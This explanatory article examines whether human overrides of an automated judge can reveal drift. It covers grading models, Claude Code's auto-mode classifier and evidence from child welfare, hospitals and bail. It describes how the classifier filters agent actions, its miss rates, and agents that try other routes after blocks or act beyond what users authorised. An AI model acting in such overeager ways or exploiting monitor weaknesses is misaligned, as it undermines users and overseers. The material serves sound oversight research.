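# Detecting drift in an automated judge from occasional human overrides

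## Automated judges, human overrides and the shortage of labels

An automated judge, also called an AI overseer, is a model that scores, approves or blocks the outputs or actions of another system. Most automated judges today are large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. They issue thousands of verdicts, such as a grade for an answer or a yes or no to a command that a software agent is about to run. People review a small share of these verdicts and occasionally replace one. Each replacement is called an override.

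An automated judge can get worse without anyone noticing when a supplier updates the model, somebody edits the judge's instructions, or new kinds of case start to arrive. The dependable way to find out is to have people label a fresh random sample of cases and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. But careful labels are expensive, and a team may have too few to detect even a large change. Overrides already occur in the course of people's work. Whether a small number of them can reveal that a judge is getting worse is mostly a statistical problem, but it is also partly psychological, because people override a verdict only after they notice something.

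### A model that grades answers

A company can't judge its customer-support agent's replies by comparing them word for word with a reference answer, because many different replies would be fine. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, compares three alternatives. Code-based checks are cheap and reproducible, but they fail valid answers that take an unexpected form. Human graders set the standard but are slow and expensive. A model grader can handle free text at scale, but its verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human ones.

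The guide works through an example in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The grading model checks three statements in a rubric: the agent showed empathy, it explained the resolution clearly, and it based its reply on the refund policy it had looked up. Ordinary code then confirms that the refund went through. Other grading models compare two answers and pick the better one.

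Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research institute RAND, tested judges that score one answer at a time against a rubric. The simplest design, a single prompt containing the whole rubric, worked best. They also ran a small pilot with non-expert human graders, three for school essays and three for biology questions. The model's scores were closer to the experts' than the non-experts' were on the essays, and there was no significant difference on the biology questions. The accuracy result deserves little weight because there were only six graders and the models are now several generations old. The result on time and money is more reliable, since the model needed less than a thousandth of either. Each essay grader spent about five hours on 47 essays, or roughly six minutes per essay.

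### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

Other judges decide whether an action happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. In Manual mode, the user must approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests one by one. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, decides instead. Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's current *permission modes* documentation. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

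Only some actions reach the classifier. Claude Code works through a fixed order of steps, and the first one that matches settles the matter:

1. The user's own rules to allow, deny or ask apply first, with exceptions. Claude Code suspends very broad permissions in auto mode, such as a rule that allows any Python command, because they would let risky commands skip review.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the working directory need no review, apart from writes to certain protected paths.
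3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which in practice means mainly shell commands and network operations.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason, usually the name of the rule that matched.

The default rules block many actions, including downloading code and running it immediately, deploying to production, and force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared code repository. The classifier also blocks pushes if the user has said in the conversation not to push, and the user can clear some blocks with a message that names the blocked action precisely.

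The classifier receives only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups, and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because they can contain hostile text. At launch, the review had two stages. A fast filter, tuned to lean towards blocking, first gave a yes or no. The model reasoned at length about the same input only if the filter flagged the action.

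Anthropic measured the effect of the second stage. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full pipeline blocked 0.4%. But the full pipeline also let through more "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised (17%, against 6.6% for the filter alone). The test set held only 52 overeager actions, and it can grow only when an agent attempts something dangerous in a real session and somebody captures and labels it. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, so the 95% confidence interval for the full pipeline's miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

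After a block, the agent usually tries a different route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In a non-interactive run, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one, which lets the agent retry it. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, the action runs and the user finds out later, if at all.

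### What counts as an override

An override is a human decision that replaces one of the automated judge's verdicts. For example, a supervisor might change a support reply's grade from pass to fail, or a developer might approve a command from the list of recently blocked actions.

A user who approves an agent's action in Manual mode is responding to the agent, because no automated judge has ruled on the action. The 97% approval rate for permission prompts reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) therefore doesn't measure how often people agree with a judge.

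An appeal is a request by someone affected by a verdict to have it reviewed. It becomes an override only if a reviewer changes the verdict. Because people rarely appeal decisions in their favour, appeals provide little evidence of wrong approvals. Complaints are even less closely tied to the judge's verdict, since a customer who complains about a refund may object to the policy, the agent or the wait, and may not know that a judge graded the conversation.

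Audit labels are the easiest to confuse with overrides, since both can come from a person checking the judge's work. In a random audit, people label every case in a random sample drawn with known probabilities, whatever the judge's verdict, so the audit records agreement as well as disagreement. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, human graders re-marked 450 answers without knowing the judge's verdicts. They disagreed with the judge on 31 answers, 22 wrong ones it had passed and 9 right ones it had failed. The sample held equal numbers of passes and fails by design, so 31 in 450 is not the judge's overall error rate, but anyone who knows the true mix of passes and fails can estimate that rate by reweighting the two halves. A count of overrides alone isn't enough to estimate it, because a verdict that stands may have been checked and agreed with, misread, or never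 opened.

An audit's statistical guarantee depends on drawing the audited cases at random, not on the judges' accuracy. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) demonstrates this with deliberately bad judges, including a panel whose scores pointed the wrong way on about 8% of cases. The guarantee held, and the poor judges only made the estimates less efficient.

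*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches many cases for signs that a system has drifted. People make overrides for real-time oversight, so using the records to detect drift gives them a second purpose that nobody designed them for.

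Judge drift is a change over time in how well the judge's verdicts agree with the intended human standard, whether the judge or its cases changed. Li (2026) stresses in *Who Drifted* that a judge is often a model behind someone else's interface, where a new version can alter the scoring without any announcement. Claude Code's classifier has changed publicly. It ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic has added blocking rules in several releases. These changes may well be improvements, but they mean that the launch figures of 0.4% and 17% describe an earlier judge.

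### The running example

Suppose a judge issues 10,000 verdicts a week and 2% of them are wrong. People inspect 200 verdicts a week, which they pick at random. The inspection rate, the share of verdicts that a person looks at, is therefore also 2%, by coincidence. When a person inspects a wrong verdict, the chance that they notice the error and override it is 50%. This is the catch rate. Nobody overrides a verdict that was right, so there are no false overrides. The expected number of overrides a week is

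$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 = 2.$$

Then the judge's error rate doubles to 4% and everything else stays the same.

| Per week, on average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong verdicts | 200 | 400 |
| Verdicts inspected | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong verdicts among those inspected | 4 | 8 |
| Overrides | 2 | 4 |

The 200 verdicts are drawn at random, but reviewers glance at each one rather than auditing it, and move on unless something looks off. Before the change, the 198 verdicts they leave alone include, on average, two wrong ones that nobody has identified.

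These assumptions make overrides look more effective than they would be in practice. Few workplaces pick cases at random or keep a steady catch rate, and 50% is a high rate to assume, given that paid testers in a study by Anthropic caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If overrides fail under these conditions, they are unlikely to work under worse ones.

### How many audit labels a doubling takes

The same team also runs a random audit, with a budget of 50 careful labels a month. How many labels does it need to tell an error rate of 4% from one of 2%?

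The answer depends on two tolerances. By convention the test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed (the 5% level), and it should detect the change 80% of the time when the change is real (80% power). If the team already knows that the old rate was 2%, the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's handbook of statistics, applies:

$$N \ge \left(\frac{s_0\, z_{1-\alpha/2} + s_1\, z_{1-\beta}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

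Here $p_0$ is the old error rate and $p_1$ the new one, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ measure how much a single label (error or no error) varies by chance at each rate. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution and encode the two tolerances: 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.842 for 80% power. With 0.02 and 0.04 this gives

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.960 \times 0.140 + 0.842 \times 0.196}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 483.$$

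In a sample of 483 labels, the team expects about ten errors at the old rate and about nineteen at the new one, so random variation seldom makes one rate look like the other. NIST cites a correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve, which raises the required sample to 533. Testing only for a rise in the error rate lowers the uncorrected figure to 391. At 50 labels a month, collecting 483 takes almost ten months.

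Assuming a known baseline is a big assumption. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) reports that teams usually compare the judge with experts once, on a convenient sample, and then rely on the judge alone. Teams do not typically justify the size of that sample, and there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many cases need human review. The samples can be small. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) checked its judges against 65 transcripts that the researchers had rated by hand. This was enough to separate good judge models from useless ones, but a judge with a 2% error rate would be expected to make only one or two errors on 65 transcripts, which is too few to estimate that rate precisely.

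A team without a reliable baseline has to estimate both rates, and both estimates are noisy. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide for clinical researchers, give the formula for comparing two estimated proportions. With $\bar p$ for the average of the two rates, the number of labels in each period is

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2} \approx 1{,}141.$$

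At 50 a month that is 23 months of labelling after the change, and the team needs as many labels again from before it.

The audit looks even weaker when each month is taken alone. A month's fifty labels contain one error on average at the old rate and two at the new. About 26% of months will show two or more errors even if the rate hasn't changed, and about 13% will show none even if it has doubled. The formulas also assume that the change came before the first label of the new period and that the team tests once, at the end. A team that runs an ordinary test every month and acts on the first alarm will exceed the 5% false alarm rate it planned for.

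A team that could afford to buy 500 labels a month would have enough for the known-baseline test in about a month, and would have much less use for overrides. But the number of labels required grows quickly as the question gets finer. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, which is still a 50% increase, takes about 1,750 labels even with a known baseline. To find out whether the judge has got worse on one type of case, the team needs the full number of labels from that type alone.

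The judge's own scores can somewhat reduce the number of human labels needed. Kim shows how to combine a few human ratings with many automated ones, so that in one example 65 human ratings are as useful as 200. The reduction depends on how well the automated scores predict human ratings. In that example they account for 70% of the variation in the human ratings, and when they account for only 10% the reduction nearly disappears. To monitor drift, however, the team has to predict where the judge is wrong, and the judge's own score is probably a poor predictor of that.

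During the ten-month wait, the judge in the example issues more than 400,000 verdicts and makes about 8,000 more errors than it would have at the old rate. People override about nine verdicts a month before the change and about seventeen after it, while the audit finds one error a month before and two after. Overrides are more common than audited errors, but each one depends on the reviewer as well as the judge. This leaves open whether two overrides a week can reveal drift better than the audit does.

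## What an override says about the judge

The number of overrides depends on how often the judge is wrong, but also on how many verdicts people check and how carefully they check them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper about institutions that have to review large volumes of AI output, gives the basic arithmetic. If a system produces $V$ outputs, a share $p$ of them are wrong and reviewers detect a share $d$ of the errors, then the institution sees $Vpd$ errors and misses $Vp(1-d)$. It can respond only to the ones it sees. In the running example, $d$ is 1% because people inspect 2% of the verdicts and notice half of the errors in them. The team sees two errors a week and misses 198.

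### The override formula

Monitoring a judge takes a slightly longer formula, which separates inspecting from noticing and allows for mistakes by the reviewers. The expected number of overrides in a period is

$$E[O] = n\,\big[\,e\,c + (1-e)\,f\,\big]$$

where

- $n$ is the number of verdicts that people inspect,
- $e$ is the share of those verdicts that are wrong,
- $c$ is the catch rate,
- $f$ is the false-override rate, meaning the chance that a person who inspects a right verdict overrides it anyway.

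The product $ec$ is the share of inspected verdicts that are wrong and that people catch, and $(1-e)f$ is the share that are right but that people replace by mistake. Here $e$ is the error rate among inspected verdicts. It matches the judge's overall error rate in the running example only because people pick cases at random.

One observed number therefore depends on four unknowns, and very different situations can produce the same count:

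| Situation | Inspected per week | Error rate | Catch rate | False-override rate | Overrides per week | Wrong verdicts per week, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 | 2% | 50% | 0% | 2 | 200 |
| Errors doubled, catch rate halved | 200 | 4% | 25% | 0% | 2 | 400 |
| Errors doubled, inspections halved | 100 | 4% | 50% | 0% | 2 | 400 |
| Errors halved, some false overrides | 200 | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 1.99 | 100 |

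The best judge in the table makes a quarter as many errors as the worst, but a supervisor who counts overrides would see no difference between them. More weeks of data wouldn't help, because the long-run averages are the same to within a hundredth of an override.

These situations are all plausible. Inspections can halve when a colleague goes on leave, and the catch rate can halve when reviewers come to trust a judge with a good record. A false-override rate of 0.5% amounts to one mistaken override a week.

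### What a rise, a fall or silence can mean

The number of inspections is the easiest unknown to remove. Software can log which verdicts a person opened, although opening a verdict isn't the same as reading it. The team can then work with overrides per inspected verdict, $r = ec + (1-e)f$. If there are no false overrides, comparing an earlier period (0) with a later one (1) gives

$$\frac{r_1}{r_0} = \frac{e_1}{e_0} \times \frac{c_1}{c_0}.$$

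The team can detect drift without knowing the catch rate $c$, as long as it stays the same. If the override rate then doubles, the error rate has doubled too, whether reviewers notice half of the errors or a tenth of them. A low catch rate makes overrides rarer, so the team has to wait longer, but it doesn't bias the comparison. Estimating the error rate itself is much harder because it requires knowing $c$.

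False overrides spoil this neat result. Suppose reviewers wrongly override 0.5% of right verdicts. When the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the override rate rises from 1.49% to 2.48%, which is an increase of 66%. If they wrongly override 2% of right verdicts, the increase is only 32%. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$r = f + e\,(c - f).$$

Overrides track errors only to the extent that people override wrong verdicts (at rate $c$) more often than right ones (at rate $f$). If $c$ and $f$ are equal, the override rate stays at $f$ however bad the judge becomes. The gap $c - f$ is therefore the main thing to look for in studies of how people behave.

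A rise in the override rate is evidence of a worse judge only if $c$ and $f$ have held steady. The rate would also rise if reviewers became stricter, or if they had read a new guideline that the judge had not received.

Recent papers interpret changes in the override rate differently. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists frequent overrides among the warning signs that a deployed model has a problem. Gaube and colleagues include clusters of overrides by clinicians among the signals that hospital safety teams should monitor, and expect those teams to work out whether the model, the data, the interface, the workload or poor training is responsible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) focuses more on the reviewers, and proposes checking whether people's disagreement with an AI agent declines over time, by analogy with research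 on how acceptance rates shift as reviewers tire. A falling override rate can therefore mean that the judge is making fewer errors or that reviewers are missing more of them. To tell which, the team needs to measure the catch rate separately, for example with planted errors.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software that AI models write, defend and test, states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate "is not reviewing", whatever the process document says. That is right over a long period but too harsh over a short one. In the running example, about 14% of weeks would pass without an override by chance. Three such weeks in a row would happen by chance in only about one in 400 three-week periods, so the team should then ask whether anyone is still reviewing.

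Managers are more likely to read silence as a sign that the judge is doing well. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for when that is justified. To support a claim that the error rate is below $q$, a team needs roughly $3/q$ audits that find no errors. If the error rate were $q$, the chance of $N$ clean audits in a row would be $(1-q)^N$, which falls below 5% when $N$ reaches about $3/q$. In the paper's own experiment, 140 clean briefs put the error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, on the generous assumption that the briefs were independent even though they came from only 20 packets of documents.

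For a threshold of $q = 2\%$, the rule requires 150 audits without an override, assuming the auditor finds every error. If reviewers catch only a share $c$ of errors, the absence of overrides limits only the product $ec$ of the error rate and the catch rate, and the requirement grows to $3/(qc)$. That is 300 audits without an override at a catch rate of 50%, and about 1,100 at the 13.6% that Anthropic's paid testers achieved on dangerous commands. If the catch rate is unknown, no number of such audits is enough, because a reviewer who misses every error would also never override the judge.

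### The Allegheny child-welfare study

Some of the best evidence on whether people override a machine more often when it is wrong comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016, the county gave them a statistical tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the estimated risk that a child will be removed from home or referred again. If any child's removal score reached 18, the tool showed a "mandatory" flag. To override the flag and close the report without an investigation, a worker needed a supervisor's approval.

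A technical glitch then caused live database queries to return zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers sometimes saw a score that the model would not have produced from the correct data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Some mismatches were not caused by the glitch, because information about the adults in a case can change after the call. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those where the law or an open investigation had already determined the decision. Researchers could not ethically have run this as an experiment, because it would have meant showing call workers false scores about real children.

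Workers were modestly more likely to override a flag when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports but only 57% of those flagged wrongly, so they overrode 34% of flags overall and 43% of wrong flags. The 34% includes the wrong flags, so the override rate for correct flags must have been somewhat lower.

Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports in that range with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the rest.

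These workers may not have been correcting the score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If call workers in Allegheny did the same, many of them made up their own minds about the reports scored 11 to 15. That protects children just as well, but it is different from noticing that the machine has made a mistake.

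De-Arteaga and colleagues say a key reason for the good results is that workers had independent access to the facts. They heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The study couldn't test these explanations, but they are plausible, and they suggest that results will be worse elsewhere. A person who checks a judge's grade for a support reply often has only the same transcript as the judge.

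Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the data with regression models in a second paper with the same main title. They confirmed that workers overrode the tool appropriately in most cases. But where closing a report required a supervisor's approval, they found slight automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite available evidence that it is wrong. The result for these mandatory flags is therefore less certain than the rest, though those cases most resemble overriding a judge.

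The individual corrections did not by themselves expose the fault. Workers dealt with one family at a time while the queries kept returning zeros, and the county discovered the glitch some time after it had deployed the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the glitch if the tool had shown them the inputs behind each score, which implies that they didn't detect it. A worker could see that a corrupted score didn't fit the family, but only someone who compared many such cases could have seen the pattern.

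Counting overrides by reviewers like these could help to reveal a catastrophic failure, but not a doubling of a small error rate. Assume the workers override 43% of wrong flags and 34% of right ones, which slightly understates how well they discriminated. If the share of wrong flags doubled from 2% to 4%, the override rate would rise only from 34.18% to 34.36%. To detect that difference at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the county would need about a million flagged reports in each period. If instead every flag went from right to wrong, the override rate would rise from 34% to 43%, and about 460 flagged reports in each period would be enough. Small changes are hard to detect because the workers also override many right flags, often for good reasons unrelated to the score.

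### What hospital override comments reveal

Hospitals have the longest experience with overrides, because their ordering software constantly warns clinicians about drug interactions, missing tests and incomplete records. Clinicians override an alert by dismissing it, which differs from reviewing an LLM judge in two ways. They can dismiss only the alerts that appear, so their overrides provide no evidence about dangers the software missed. Dismissing an alert is also the easy option, so tired clinicians override more, whereas a tired reviewer of an LLM judge would probably leave the verdict alone.

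Many systems let the clinician type a reason for overriding an alert. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, nobody routinely read these comments until a student researcher noticed that some of them sounded furious. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then checked whether the comments could identify faulty alert rules. Of the 282 rules that had triggered an alert over almost two years, they examined the 120 with at least ten comments. They sampled up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with the patient's chart and the rule's logic. They counted a rule as broken if it had fired at least once against its own stated logic. Of the 120 rules, 75 were faulty, including 62 that were broken and another 13 that overlooked an important piece of clinical data.

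Some of the faults were simple. One rule was supposed to fire when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium (K) or no recent potassium test. If the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number, the rule could fire even though the patient had a recent, normal result. One clinician wrote, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3." After the repair, the rule's weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

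The researchers then tried to rank the 120 rules automatically, with the faulty ones at the top. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, and is 0.5 for guessing.

| Ranking method | AUC | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert | 0.487 | 8 |
| Share of comments with "cranky" words or punctuation | 0.723 | 16 |
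| Share of comments flagged by a simple text classifier | 0.738 | 17 |

A random ranking would put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20, so the frequency of comments was no better than chance, but their wording was quite informative. The classifier, trained on comments that a researcher had labelled by hand, barely beat the word list. The hospital group dropped the classifier because the comments average 25 characters and staff can read a day's worth. It kept the word list to highlight cranky comments in a daily email of all override comments to the team that maintains the alerts.

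The study doesn't directly test whether counting overrides works, though its result is discouraging for anyone who plans to do so. "Frequency" here means comments per alert, and clinicians dismiss many alerts without typing anything. Aaron and colleagues also compared different rules with one another and did not examine change over time. One rule may attract more comments than another because it interrupts busier people, but a sudden rise in comments about a single rule might still indicate a fault. The result is still a reason not to use override rates to decide which of two judges is better, because the two may have different reviewers and different kinds of case.

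The success of the wording may also be overstated, because the researchers found the faults by following up comments. A rule with a fault that nobody complained about would count as sound. They acknowledge that their rankings predict which rules a reader of comments would investigate, which is only a proxy for which rules are faulty.

Unlike methods that look for change, comments can expose a rule that has been wrong since it was installed. If a judge has always rejected a certain kind of valid answer, humans will override it at a steady rate, and a drift detector will treat that rate as normal.

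A single comment can reveal a fault if it gives a reason. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that warned anaesthetists when a heart patient had not received a beta blocker before surgery. One user overrode it with the comment that the patient "already received beta blocker". The patient had taken carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the alert's drug list. After staff added it, the alert fired 97% less often.

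Most comments are less useful. Rubins and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100 override comments and 100 comments submitted through a separate feedback link. Only about a fifth were complaints that the alert had fired inappropriately. Slightly more gave a clinical exception, such as a patient going home that day. A tenth came from people who had accepted the alert or had just typed the information it required, and 5% were compliments. Counting all of these comments as evidence of error would produce a very high false-override rate.

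### A sharp rise in overrides at Mayo Clinic

In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) plotted overrides over time, from January to June 2023, for about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert at Mayo Clinic's hospitals. Eleven kinds accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these had a stable trend in overrides, while overrides of the other three rose sharply.

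One of the three alerts warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. A technical group reviewed how the alert was built and found no logical error and no change to the software in that period. Interviews with clinical staff provided a better explanation. Mayo had just ended universal masking for COVID-19 and now required masks only around high-risk patients. The alert also interrupted bedside nurses, who regarded isolation checks as the job of infection-control staff. Many of the nurses at that site were new, and its patients were unusually complex.

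The investigators therefore found a real problem by following the trend, although the rule itself hadn't changed. This reference's definition of judge drift includes changes in the cases, so an alert that stops fitting hospital practice would qualify, though a narrower definition might exclude it. A team that took the rise as proof of a broken rule would have searched the code for a fault that wasn't there.

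This example also shows the difference between counts and rates. Clinicians overrode 95.0% of the stable alerts and 95.3% of the rising ones. At such a high override rate, the number of overrides can double only if the alert fires about twice as often. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from $n$ in the formula, the number of verdicts shown to people, rather than from a change in how people responded. These rates are six-month averages, not a before-and-after comparison, so they could hide a small change in behaviour. Still, a 95% override rate can rise by only five points, so it is nearly useless for measuring whether an alert has got worse.

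### How often overrides are mistaken

Because wrong verdicts are rare, even a low false-override rate can make a large share of overrides mistaken. Suppose 30% of the two weekly overrides in the running example are mistakes. Reviewers then wrongly override an average of 0.6 of the 196 correct verdicts they inspect each week, a false-override rate of only 0.3%.

In hospital studies, the share of overrides that are appropriate varies widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, many of which had physicians or pharmacists decide afterwards whether each override was appropriate. Across the studies that reported a figure, the appropriate share ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It also varied greatly with the type of alert, from 63.4% to 100% for drug allergies and from 0% to 95% for interactions between drugs.

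These ratings seem to track harm to patients. In one intensive-care study in the review, patients suffered actual or potential harm from a drug 16.5 times per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.7 times per 100 appropriate ones. But an appropriate override doesn't mean the alert was wrong. The raters accepted reasons such as "will monitor as recommended", where the software had correctly identified a risk and the doctor had decided to manage it. Anyone who counts appropriate overrides as software errors will overestimate the software's error rate.

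Overrides look less reliable in bail decisions, where judges in many American courts receive an algorithm's recommendation and may depart from it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimate that 90% of the judges they studied performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than at random. A reviewer who overrides at random has $c = f$, so their overrides carry no information about errors. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

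If the reviewers of an automated judge were similarly mixed, pooling their overrides would make drift much harder to detect. Suppose one reviewer in ten has a gap $c - f$ of 50 points and the others have no gap. When the judge's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the pooled override rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point, compared with a full point if every reviewer had the 50-point gap. A team that could identify its good reviewers would detect drift far more easily by tracking their overrides separately.

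The broader literature mostly agrees with the bail study. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews experiments and field evidence, and concludes that people are typically wrong about when to depart from an algorithm. It mentions Allegheny as an exception.

Reviewers of LLM judges may do better than reviewers of bail and child-welfare tools, because many of an LLM judge's verdicts concern things a person can check, such as whether a reply follows the refund policy. Bail and child-welfare tools forecast the future, so even a careful person with the whole file can't tell whether a particular prediction will come true.

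The most direct evidence on such a task is discouraging, though. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had GPT-4o judge whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI-written answer. For 14 topics, human assessors saw the model's label and could change it, so each change was an override in the sense used here. They changed 28% of 4,165 labels. For another 22 topics, assessors worked without seeing the label and disagreed with it 44% of the time. If the two sets of topics were equally hard, showing people the label removed more than a third of the disagreements. The study doesn't show how many of those would have been human mistakes and how many were model errors that people let through.

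The researchers next drew a random sample of the disagreements, 15 per topic, and had another person judge them from scratch. Where assessors had overridden the model's label, this independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessor 37% of the time, so more of the overrides looked wrong than right. The assessors had sometimes missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, or relied on what they already knew about the topic instead of on the passage.

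Thakur and colleagues used only one independent judge, who could also be wrong, and their sample of about 210 overrides is small. Reasonable people can also disagree about the middle category, "partial support". GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a better judge makes fewer errors for people to catch. If people keep making mistakes at the same rate, a larger share of their overrides will be false.

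### No test yet with a known drift date

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run an override-based detector on an automated judge whose date of drift was known. Without such a study, estimates of how quickly overrides would reveal drift depend on assumptions about $c$ and $f$, and evidence from other fields barely narrows their possible values.

The closest case is an accident that Rubins and colleagues describe. A hospital system had an alert for anaesthetists whose patients were taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a class of drugs that can interact with anaesthetics. Staff temporarily changed the rule to fire for every adult so that they could capture a screenshot more easily, and that version went live by mistake. Negative feedback began to arrive within minutes of the clinics opening, much sooner than reports through the ordinary IT help desk. The team fixed the rule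 within four hours, but by then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. The repaired alert appears in about 1.5 encounters a day.

The low background rate of feedback helps to explain this impressive speed. Users clicked one of the feedback faces on no more than 0.03% of alerts at either hospital system in the study, so a couple of thousand alerts would normally produce one rating or none. Several complaints about the same alert in one morning stood out at once. But the team used ratings with comments, not a count of overrides. The fault was also extreme, since nearly every alert became wrong overnight. That is much closer to the case in which every Allegheny flag goes wrong than to an error rate that rises slowly from 2% to 4%.

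Teams that monitor LLM judges have mostly used other signals. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge that decides whether to show, revise or drop automatically written explanations of recommendations. Every week people label about 300 of these explanations, spread across the judge's three outcomes and weighted towards new catalogue items. That is about 26 times the audit budget in the running example. The judge stayed within the range of human agreement on every metric in every weekly sample of a large online trial, so the monitoring was never tested on a real decline. Reading the cases revealed recurring failures that the agreement scores had missed, much as the wording of comments did in Boston. Li avoids reviewers' habits by having the current judge rescore an anchor set, whose items and human labels never change.

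A proper test of overrides would replace the judge on a date the reviewers didn't know, log every inspection, and plant enough known errors to measure how often reviewers catch them before and after the change. Some companies may already have part of the data. Anthropic, for example, knows when it switched the model behind Claude Code's classifier. If it also records how often users approve actions the classifier has blocked, it could check whether that rate changed on the same day.

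## Testing the override rate week after week

In the running example, the share of inspected verdicts that people override rises from 1% to 2% when the judge gets worse. If the example's assumptions hold and software logs every inspection, a supervisor who checks the figures every Monday has a purely statistical problem, which is to decide how many overrides should raise an alarm given that the check will be repeated every week.

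### Why an ordinary weekly test fails

The obvious rule is to test each week separately at the 5% level. With 200 inspections and an override rate of 1%, about 5% of weeks will contain five or more overrides by chance, so five is the natural alarm level. A single test of this kind is reasonable. But if nothing changes for a year, the chance that all 52 independent tests stay quiet is

$$0.95^{52} \approx 0.07.$$

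The supervisor therefore has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, and should expect two or three.

Raising the alarm level to eight overrides a week lowers the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but makes the rule very slow. After the judge's error rate doubles, an average week has four overrides and only about one week in 20 has eight or more, so the average wait for an alarm is about 20 weeks. The rule is slow because it tests each week separately. Four weeks with six overrides each would be strong evidence of a change (24 overrides where the team expected eight), but would not trigger an alarm.

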